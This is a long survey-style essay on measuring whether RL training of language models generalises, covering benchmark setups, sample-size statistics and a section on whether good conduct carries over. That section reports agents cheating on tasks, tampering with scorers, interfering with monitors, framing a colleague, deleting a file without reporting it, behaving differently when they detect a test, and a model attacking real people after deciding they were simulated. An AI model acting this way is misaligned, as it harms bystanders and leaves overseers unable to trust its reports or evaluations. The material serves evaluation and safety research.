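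ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarises long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the setups in detail for the previous version of the model. The scores are in per cent.

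| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The score depends heavily on how much the model reasons before each action in the standard setup, but hardly at all in the adapted setup. In the standard setup, the model did better with no reasoning than with low effort, perhaps because a model that can't reason in private has to work things out in notes, which the standard setup keeps. The adapted runs cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for maximum effort.

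OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and summarising its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official setup at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and its oldest actions once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra confirm that the effect is large.

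Comparing scores from different setups can overstate progress between models. ARC Prize's results list GPT-5.6 at 7.8% with the standard setup and GPT-6 at 99.95% with the adapted one. With the standard setup, GPT-6 scored 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for basing claims about artificial general intelligence on the higher score alone.

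Which setup is better depends on what one wants to know. OpenAI argues that keeping the reasoning matches how it trains its models and how people use them. ARC Prize told The Decoder that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It also believes that a truly general system should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. Since GPT-6 Astra's release, ARC Prize has promised to report both scores with clear labels.

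The gap between the scores is also evidence about generalisation. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so in the standard setup they have to play unfamiliar games with an unfamiliar kind of memory. GPT-6.2 Astra plays almost perfectly when its reasoning is retained, but scores about 30 points lower in the standard setup. Neither score shows what RL contributed, because there is no published score for the model before RL.

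Smaller transfer studies face the same issue. Xi and colleagues allowed agents 30 turns per task when training in ALFWorld and 5 when training in SearchQA, but 20 in every test. The fixed test limit makes the tests comparable, but an agent trained in SearchQA has never had to manage an attempt longer than 5 turns. Testing the starting model and the trained agents under several turn limits would show how much of a change in held-out scores comes from the new environment and how much from the new limit.

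## Whether good conduct carries over beyond training

An agent that has to make a failing program pass its tests can repair the program or tamper with the tests. A capable model may be able to do both, so a measure of its ability doesn't show which it will choose. A model can also keep all its skill in an unfamiliar environment but use it differently. The experiments on transfer between environments measured only whether agents succeeded, and a success rate can count bad conduct as success.

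*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models' attempts at 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, for example by finding a published solution on the internet. The models passed only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating, and cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Only a stricter version of the prompt banned searching for solutions, so some of this cheating may reflect unclear rules. Either way, the pass rate was a poor measure of what the models could solve on their own.

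### Conditional policies

In RL, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, study policies that behave well on some kinds of prompt and badly on others. They treat a language model as a mixture of several such policies:

π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x) + …

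Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and the weights w add up to 1. RL may change these weights without changing the policies themselves.

The researchers first analysed a simplified case in which training can change nothing but the weights. Each weight depends on a score, with a higher score giving a larger weight, and training changes the score of policy i at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is that policy's average reward on the training prompts and r̄ is the average reward of the whole mixture. Suppose that two policies have a weight of 0.5 each, and that one earns an average reward of 0.6 and the other earns nothing. Then r̄ is 0.3, so the first policy's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and the second's falls at the same rate. Only rewards on training prompts appear in the formula. A policy's behaviour on any other prompt has no effect on its weight.

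Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight on any policy earning less than the best reward eventually shrinks towards zero, and that if two policies tie for the best reward, the one that started with more weight increases its lead. The second result explains how RL can favour a policy that behaves well only on prompts like those in training. Such a policy earns the same reward in training as one that behaves well everywhere, so if it started with more weight, it pulls further ahead.

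### Training on one label and failing on another

To test this on real models, the researchers put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of multiple-choice questions. They wrote example responses for two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. Each response begins with the name of the active policy. After SFT on equal numbers of responses from each policy, Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, responded as each about half the time.

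RL then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model's accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma model's 65%, while its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were identical apart from the label, so the model could evidently still answer them. RL on the B questions had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in an experiment that used two different question sets instead of labels.

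Barzdukas and colleagues always took the model's most likely response, which magnifies small imbalances in the mixture. They give this as the reason accuracy on A did not simply double when Alice's share doubled. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy did double, from 30% to 60%.

Neither policy in this experiment answered both kinds of question, so RL had no good policy to select. The same was true of a larger version with six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered questions with a different set of three labels. RL on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered all three. Accuracy reached about 60% on those labels and dropped to zero on the others.

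A third experiment is more informative because two policies could earn the full reward. Each question was labelled with a year, and the three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. In the SFT data, 80% of the examples came from the 2024 policy, 15% from the 2025 policy and 5% from the 2026 policy. After RL on questions labelled 2025, which the 2025 and 2026 policies answer equally well, the model used the 2025 policy 81% of the time. As the mathematics predicts, it favoured the narrower of the two policies, which had started with three times as many examples.

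A second round of RL, on questions labelled 2026, raised the 2026 policy's share to 96%. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero because no policy in the mixture answered them. If a real model behaved like this, a developer who regularly retrained it on recent tasks would fix each failure only after it appeared.

The researchers planted these policies themselves and used an obvious label to distinguish the prompts. They describe the result as an existence proof, and it does not estimate how often ordinary training produces such a model. It does change how to interpret a poor score in a new setting. The BabyAI agent that lost most of its WebShop score may have lost the ability to shop or only stopped using it.

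### From cheating in training to other misconduct

Bad conduct learned during RL can also carry over to other settings. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) found that models that learned reward hacking in Anthropic's own programming environments went on to behave badly in unrelated tests. Outside researchers could not check how general this was because they had no access to the models or the details of their training.

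In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore repeated the experiment with open models. They trained the models with RL on programming problems and deliberately left three loopholes in the software that checked the solutions. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the model first learned about the loopholes through fine-tuning on roughly 70,000 invented articles and papers, and the prompt did not mention them. They then gave the trained models adapted versions of Anthropic's six tests of misconduct.

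For comparison, they ran the same RL with the loopholes closed. This control, which many of the experiments on ability lacked, separates the effect of learning to cheat from any other effect of RL.

In the version with prompts, all four models learned to cheat in most settings, even though the prompt forbade it. In the version with articles, two Olmo 3 models learned to cheat and two of OpenAI's open models did not. The table gives the Olmo models' rates of misconduct in per cent, with two training runs for each size. Frame Colleague covers incriminating a coworker, and Monitor Disruption covers interfering with a monitor.

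| Model | Open-ended questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |

The averages imply that there was no misconduct on the two remaining tests. In the first run, Frame Colleague accounts for 84% of the total, and without it the average would be 2.4%. An evaluator who asked this model only open-ended questions would have found misconduct in one answer out of 40 and had no reason to expect it in two thirds of the answers to Frame Colleague.

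It is less certain how much of this came from learning to cheat. The increase on Frame Colleague was statistically significant for both sizes, but the 7B model's overall increase was less clearly significant because the comparison model trained without loopholes had also become slightly worse. The invented articles alone raised misconduct in two of the four models before any RL, which Anthropic had not seen in its own experiment. When the researchers combined the articles with the prompts, one of OpenAI's models learned to cheat, but its rate of misconduct fell. Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating inconsistently led to other misconduct, which seems right. Their results support Anthropic's finding as something that can happen, but not as a general rule.

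These results imply that evaluators need to report conduct separately for conversation and for work with tools, and to include situations in which misconduct would benefit the model or help it finish a task. The theory of conditional policies also suggests testing safety-trained models in more than one context. If a developer rewards good conduct only in conversation, a policy that behaves well in conversation and badly as an agent earns the full reward. Testing such a model in conversation would be an in-distribution test, so a harder test would use a kind of task that the safety training left out.

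Conduct can also change without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which AI agents worked in teams and could see one another's submissions. The experiments covered six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 70% cheated when they later got a new problem and an empty record of submissions, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no submissions before. Many agents now work in teams, but a test that runs each agent alone from a fresh start would miss this effect.

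### Cheating rates of current models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that each model attempts every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

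The table gives the average share of runs in which a model cheated. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
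| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom scores are far too large to be noise. Small differences mean less, because very different patterns of cheating can produce the same average over 25 scenarios. A model would score 4% if it cheated in 4% of the runs in every scenario, but also if it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. The second pattern would be much easier to find and avoid. Even a model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios could be prone to cheating in up to about 11% of scenarios of the same kind, at the 95% confidence level.

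Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so a low rate is unlikely to come from training on these exact scenarios. But without the training data, an outsider can't tell how closely the scenarios resemble the training tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate could mean that honest conduct carries over widely, or that OpenAI trained it against very similar shortcuts. Gemini 3.8 Flash's high rate is easier to interpret, because whatever Google did to discourage cheating did not carry over to these tasks.

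In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that cheating on low-stakes tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings. The Olmo results give this view some support, but they also show that one rate of misconduct can be a poor guide to another. Developers concerned about high-stakes settings would do better to test in them directly.

Cheating rates also depend on how the evaluators define and detect cheating. UK AISI counts a run of its cybersecurity tasks as cheating if the model goes outside the task's scope or breaks the rules. It uses another language model to find these cases, and treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some. According to a Chinese news report, 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, the rates from July 2026 ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which attempted to cheat in 67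 of 475 runs. In the Kouremetis study, also on cybersecurity tasks, the rate with ordinary instructions was 33.0%.

The wording of the prompt also makes a large difference. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, which is much too large a fall to be chance. Four models cheated more under stricter prompts, but each made only 23 attempts per prompt, so a few of these increases could be chance. A cheating rate therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and evaluators testing whether good conduct generalises should vary the instructions as well as the tasks.

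### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would score as well as one that behaves well everywhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, therefore limits what can be concluded from all the measurements above, including the cheating rates.

OpenAI states that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic tries to measure whether models also act on that knowledge. In its automated audits, an investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how far awareness of a test influenced what the model did. A rating of 6 or more means that this awareness shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation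 awareness*, notes that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts were rated 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. This is a fair criticism. A model could respond to a suspected test by behaving better, by taking the situation less seriously, or by making some choice that has nothing to do with safety. The 43% includes all of these. What evaluators need to know is the model's evaluation invariance, meaning how far its behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is in a test.

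The danger of taking a situation less seriously has already appeared in practice. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers had similar problems to a lesser degree.

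Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The incident strongly supports this, since the model had the same excuse when the people were real. Good conduct is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because that suspicion could be why it behaved well.

Newer models behaved better in this kind of situation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic hypothesises that updated training environments reduced the biased reasoning, and offers some evidence. Test scores would be the same under either explanation, and only behaviour in real use would differ.

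### Test designs that reduce the problem

One way to measure evaluation invariance is to give a model two versions of the same task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like real work, and calculate

sensitivity = misconduct rate in the realistic version − misconduct rate in the obvious test

A value near zero would be reassuring only if the model believed the realistic version. Comparing runs in which the model happens to suspect a test with runs in which it doesn't is a poor substitute. If the model were suspicious in 480 of 500 runs, only 20 would remain, and one case of misconduct among them would give a rate of 5% with a standard error of about 5 points. Those 20 runs may also involve different kinds of task from the other 480.

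More realistic tests make the comparison easier. AIAIAI.FYI recommends giving test environments realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can show a model that it is being tested. The site reports that OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, and by using auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. Monitoring real work largely avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it finds misconduct only after the model has had a chance to do harm. Monitors can also miss cases, as UK AISI acknowledges about its own. Monitoring may become less effective too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

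If a task can't be solved within the rules, any success shows that the model broke them, and evaluators don't have to judge whether a clever solution was legitimate. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct as severe as what its models did in cybersecurity incidents, and it has since added a task of this kind, a deliberately misconfigured security exercise. The task tests conduct under only one kind of pressure, though, and a model may behave differently when an honest solution exists but takes longer.

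Researchers can also test the evaluations themselves by planting a faulty conditional policy in a model and counting how often an evaluation finds it. A method that misses a policy triggered by a plain label would probably miss a subtler one. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because faults that arise naturally may look different from planted ones.

A behavioural test can reveal a conditional policy only if it includes the condition. Evaluators can write "Year: 2027" at the top of a question, as Barzdukas and colleagues did, but they can't reproduce every way that real work in 2027 will differ from tests run in 2026.

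## Costs and trade-offs in building such evaluations

An evaluator who varies difficulty, wording, subject and instructions soon has dozens of test conditions. Each condition needs its own problems, and supporting a claim about a training method also requires several trained models. Few teams have the resources for all of this, so most have to decide which weaknesses in the evaluation to accept.

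### Generated and natural tasks

A program can generate as many problems as an evaluator wants, supply the answers, and change one property at a time. Yuan and colleagues, for example, knew exactly which skills and combinations their model had practised because they had invented their string functions. They couldn't have known this with a collection of real programming problems.

Natural problems are closer to what people want models to do than artificial tasks such as removing repeated letters from nonsense strings. But natural problems usually differ from the training problems in several ways at once. In the Generalization Spectrum experiment, for example, the unrelated problems also had higher difficulty ratings.

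OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* introduced an early compromise, CoinRun, a platform game that was simpler than Sonic the Hedgehog but still hard for the algorithms of the time. Familiar tasks aren't necessarily representative, though. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton compared several versions of Hopper, a standard simulated robot. They found that the versions did not seem to represent one another, and showed that the choice of benchmark suite can drastically change how an algorithm is judged.

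It often makes sense to look for an effect in generated tasks, where its cause is easier to identify, and then check whether it also appears in a smaller set of natural tasks.

### Small experiments and finished models

Researchers who train their own models can change one thing and observe its effect. Barzdukas and colleagues could explain why their model failed on questions labelled B because they had chosen the policies, the labels and the rewards. But most of these experiments are small, using models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters and short training runs. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that leading labs use about a million environments for agentic RL, and that large runs occupy more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks. One model, Beam, made over 100 million attempts during RL, more than a thousand times the roughly 87,000 answers behind the main RL results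 of the Generalization Spectrum.

The best argument for small experiments is that some of their findings follow from the algorithm and so hold at any model size. For example, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. But other results have reversed at a different model size. In the SPARKLE experiment, providing plans hurt the performance of a 7B starting model and helped that of a 32B one. RL training in BabyAI raised a 3B agent's WebShop score but sharply lowered a 7B agent's.

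Testing a finished frontier model avoids the question of scale, but outsiders can't see its training data, so they can measure how well it does on a seemingly unusual problem but can't tell whether the problem was unusual for that model. Published models with documented RL data, such as the 18 that Hu and colleagues compared, are only a partial solution because they differ in many other ways.

### How many problems a comparison needs

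Suppose a team wants to detect a 5-point difference between two models that each solve about half the problems. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, which means that it would detect a true difference of this size four times out of five. The number of problems is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

where d is the difference, 0.05, and v is the variance that each problem contributes. If each model gets its own random set of problems, v is 0.25 + 0.25, and n is about 1,570 per model. A profile with 20 cells, such as five difficulty levels in each of four subjects, would need about 31,000.

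Giving both models the same problems greatly reduces the number needed, because a problem that both solve or both fail gives no evidence about which is better. If the models disagree on a fifth of the problems, v falls to 0.2 − 0.05² = 0.1975 and n falls to about 620. Twenty cells then need about 12,400 problems. The reduction is smaller when training has changed the model a lot. If the models disagree on two fifths of the problems, n is about 1,250.

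Miller also calculates the smallest difference between two models' scores that a test of fixed size can reliably detect. Chen and colleagues' distance test has 80 problems per bin. If the two models get different results on a fifth of the problems in a bin, the smallest detectable difference is about 14 percentage points.

Many claims about generalisation take more problems to test than a single gain does, because they compare two gains, each with its own noise. For example, showing that a gain is 5 points larger on nearby problems than on distant ones takes about 1,240 problems per cell.

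An evaluation can use fewer problems if it samples more answers to each one. If half of the variance comes from randomness in the models' answers, sampling four answers per problem would reduce the number of problems needed from 620 to about 390, but increase the number of answers per model from 620 to about 1,560. This is worthwhile when experts have to write the problems, but not when a program can generate them.

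Variants of one problem provide less information than the same number of independent problems. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes statistical models for grouped, related questions and for comparing more than two language models at once. As a rough guide, m related problems with a correlation of r provide as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With five instances of each of 100 templates and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 problems are equivalent to about 167 independent ones. Adding new templates is therefore more useful than adding instances of old ones.

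Some tasks can also be scored in more detail than pass or fail. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored released runs from eight agent benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests, the top ten tied when the pass mark was the median human score, although their contest scores differed. In a new run of Terminal-Bench, models with equal pass rates differed more than tenfold on a quantity that pass-or-fail scoring had left out. Graded scores like these suit tasks with a natural measure such as speed, but a mathematics problem with one right answer has no such measure.

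### How many training runs a comparison needs

All of these calculations compare two particular models. Training the same model again with another random seed changes the order of the problems and the sampled answers, which gives a somewhat different model. A team comparing methods also has to allow for this variation.

*Memory or a Clock?*, a study of agents in a simulated grid world, separates the sources of noise in a formula that also fits language models. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) gives the variance of a paired difference for each seed as

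V = seed variance + (seed-by-task variance / tasks) + (evaluation noise / (tasks × attempts))

Seed-by-task variance arises because one training run may happen to be better than another at certain tasks. Using more tasks and more attempts reduces this variance and the variation between attempts, but only more training runs can average out differences in overall performance between runs.

Two recent studies measured fairly little variation between runs. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent three times with each of two methods and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points, in-distribution and out-of-distribution. *DAGent* (2026) reports less than 1.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter model, from three runs per method. The table shows how many runs of each method a comparison would need for 80% power, with a minimum of two. Its last row assumes much more variation than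 either study found.

| Standard deviation between runs | 5-point difference | 3-point difference | 2-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.6 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 5.0 | 16 | 44 | 99 |

The right row is hard to choose because three runs give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation: an estimate of 1.0 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.5 to 6.3. The runs in *MLToolBench* also shared one SFT checkpoint, so they don't capture any variation from SFT. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeating an identical recipe produced about twice as much variance as the sampling of test problems did. *What Outcome RL Buys* used two control runs to set its threshold, and bases no claim on a difference smaller than about 3 points.

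Ignoring variation between runs badly overstates a test's power. With 620 shared problems and one run per method, a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs lowers the power to detect a 5-point difference from 80% to about 41%, and a standard deviation of 5 points lowers it to about 10%. Even with unlimited problems, the power would reach only 60% at a standard deviation of 1.6.

Single runs are nonetheless common. The main results of *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) come from one run per combination of method, environment and model, though some additional experiments use two. In *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026), a version of GRPO that adds noise inside the model led ordinary GRPO by 1.0 and 0.7 points with two seeds. Pooling 21,342 answers gave a p-value of 0.00027, which is strong evidence about those particular models but much weaker evidence about the method. The paper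 calls its two seeds "variance indicators, not distributions".

Repeating training runs takes much more compute with larger models. The OpenRSI Index, a planned benchmark for AI research agents, lists 20,864 GPU-hours for one run of a task that involves RL post-training of a 122-billion-parameter model. If a training run took that much compute, 16 runs of each of two methods would take about 670,000 GPU-hours. This is the most practical reason that controlled studies use small models.

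### Public, private and model-written tests

A public test lets other researchers repeat a result and find mistakes. Because the runs on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, were available to re-score, Hu could show that the scores of neighbouring agents in its top ten differ by less than the errors in its checks. In October, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI would audit benchmarks. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported there that Epoch had graded one more benchmark as verified and three as flawed, while four others provided too little information for a verdict.

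Developers can train on any public evaluation, deliberately or by accident, and outsiders can seldom prove it. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private for this reason, but readers then have to trust the company's definition of cheating and its judgement of borderline cases.

Replacing the problems regularly helps prevent contamination, but it makes scores from different dates harder to compare. If an unchanged older model falls from 60% to 55% on a new edition, that edition is probably about 5 points harder for models like it. Evaluators should therefore retest a few old models on each edition. For generated problems, they can publish the program that generates them but keep the random numbers secret until testing is over. Anyone can then reproduce the exact test, though developers can still use the program to make practice problems.

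Language models can write problems that are too varied for a simple program to generate, and for much less than experts charge. Chen and colleagues could hardly have written hundreds of false-rule problems by hand. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker from the data company Surge warned that AI-written items make tests circular, and that useful tests increasingly need people who can do more than the models. Surge sells skilled human work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the concern is reasonable because a model that writes both a problem and its answer may build its own mistakes into the test.

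An audit has to be fairly large to show that few test items are faulty. If reviewers check 50 random items and find nothing wrong, up to about 6% of all items could still be faulty. Lowering that limit to 1% requires checking about 300 items and finding no faults. The acceptable share of faulty items depends on the differences one wants to measure. If 5% of the items are unsolvable for every model, a 5-point lead shrinks to 4.75 points, which hardly matters. But the same share of faulty items could easily decide the order of two models that both score 94%.

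### A profile or one number

A profile shows where a model improved and can reveal losses that an average hides, such as the BabyAI agent's lost shopping ability. But a developer who has to choose one checkpoint needs a way to weigh the cells against each other. Publishing only a profile leaves the weighting to each reader, who may look only at the cell that supports a preferred conclusion.

Profiles also create more opportunities for false alarms. If two models are equally good everywhere and a team tests 20 independent cells at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. The Python library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across every comparison, including those that a user might not have reported. In its strictest step, the correction requires each of 20 cells to pass at the 0.25% level, which raises the number of problems needed per cell from 620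 to about 1,180.

The simplest solution is to name one main comparison before training, test it at the usual significance level, and publish the full set of results beside it as description. For example, the main comparison might be the average gain on the three sets of problems most distant from the training data. The team then has one comparison that can clearly fail, and readers can still see whether a single set of problems produced the gain.

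### From many tests to a ranking

Vinitsky wants researchers to test RL algorithms on a very large number of benchmarks and keep only the changes that beat the previous best under an agreed ranking rule. He wants the evidence to at least be broad, because nobody can say how existing benchmarks relate to the problem that eventually matters. He links to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which ranks agents with voting methods by treating each task as a voter that ranks them by their scores. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) had also proposed voting rules for combining benchmark results.

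The choice of rule can change the winner. Suppose that three methods have these scores on five tests:

| Method | Each of tests 1–3 | Each of tests 4–5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 30 | 49.2 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 52.0 |
| C | 40 | 35 | 38.0 |

B has the best average, but A beats B on three of the five tests, so A wins a majority vote between the two. The Borda count, another voting rule, gives a method one point for each rival it beats on each test. With only A and B, A wins 3 to 2. Adding C gives A 6 points, B 7 and C 2, so B wins, even though C never came first on any test and the results for A and B stayed the same.

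Averaging scores across tests makes sense when a point means the same on every test. Counting which model wins more tests makes more sense when one test measures accuracy and another measures speed, but this counts a 2-point win the same as a 10-point one. That loses important information about generalisation, because small gains on three familiar tests should not outweigh large drops on two unfamiliar ones.

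Vinitsky acknowledges that the benchmarks he proposes would still be stand-ins that may not resemble the problem people care about. They would also take a lot of computing, since even 50 seeds can be too few for a statistically significant claim. He recommends PufferLib, a library of very fast simulated environments, but notes that it mainly helps algorithms limited by the number of environment steps rather than the number of training updates. It would help less with language models, because generating answers takes much of the computing time.

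The figure of 50 seeds comes from RL research in general, and fine-tuned language models may vary less between seeds. But estimating average transfer still takes many environments. The gains across the 20 held-out entries in Xi and colleagues' 7B matrix had a standard deviation of about 8 points. If future environments vary as much, estimating the average transfer gain to within 2 points would take around 65 new ones. Testing four environments very precisely would leave most of the uncertainty about that average.

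*Position* responds differently to the same costs, arguing that rigorous benchmarking is often too expensive for RL researchers and that they should run more controlled experiments to explain how an algorithm behaves. This suits a small team better, because an experiment on one cause can succeed with a few environments, whereas a ranking needs many. But these experiments don't show an engineer which algorithm to use next, which is what Vinitsky wants to know.

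Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, is more positive about them. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) acknowledges that competition over a measure can corrupt it (Goodhart's law). But in an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he defends benchmarks on the grounds that the ranking of models often carries over from one dataset to another, even though accuracy figures rarely do. Popular image classifiers rank largely the same on CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

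That is impressive evidence that a benchmark can identify better methods, but RL has no comparable record. The Hopper results are evidence against it, and RL's lead over SFT on distant programming problems disappeared when Zhang and colleagues used more training problems. Image classifiers also all learned the same kind of task from a fixed training set, while RL methods differ in which problems they can learn from.

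Hardt sees two reasons that language models weaken the old regularity. One is that nobody can control what a model saw in training, so a worse model may have been better prepared for the test. His remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them. This is fair if the aim is to find the model with the most potential. But a test of generalisation needs unfamiliar problems, and fine-tuning would make them familiar.

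The other reason is that benchmarks now combine many tasks. Hardt argues that a more diverse set of tasks necessarily makes the ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes, and that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders, as C did in the example. Vinitsky's plan would therefore make the evaluation broader but the ranking less stable.

Dhar and colleagues think breadth is worth measuring for its own sake. They keep the idea of generality, which they first define as a model's expected performance over a whole distribution of tasks. Evaluators would sample new tasks from that distribution as uses change. They reject the ideas that a fixed set of tasks can stand for all others and that scores reveal an underlying quantity called intelligence. In their example, engineers build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer prepares it only for handball and badminton,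 and the robot fails at polo.

This is a good argument for sampling tasks instead of keeping a well-known list. But someone has to choose the distribution, which puts unstated weights on the tasks, so Vinitsky's criticism of unstated targets still applies. The definition is also an average, and Dhar and colleagues' own proof shows that an average can't distinguish models with different difficulty curves. Breadth is easier to defend when evaluators sample tasks by a published rule and report the scores separately.

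### When a test becomes a training target

A test can influence training even if no one trains on its problems. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* describes how developers use benchmark scores to choose data mixes, settings and the checkpoint to release. Suppose a team uses a 200-problem test to pick the best of 20 equally good checkpoints, and any two checkpoints disagree on a fifth of the problems. Luck alone will make the winner's score about 4 points too high on average.

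If a new test shows that models can't combine skills, developers will write training problems that combine skills, probably in a similar format. If the test's generator is public, they can use it to produce those problems. The model may then improve a great deal on the test, and some of that improvement may be useful. But the test is now in-distribution, so a high score shows that the training worked and no longer shows that the skill transfers.

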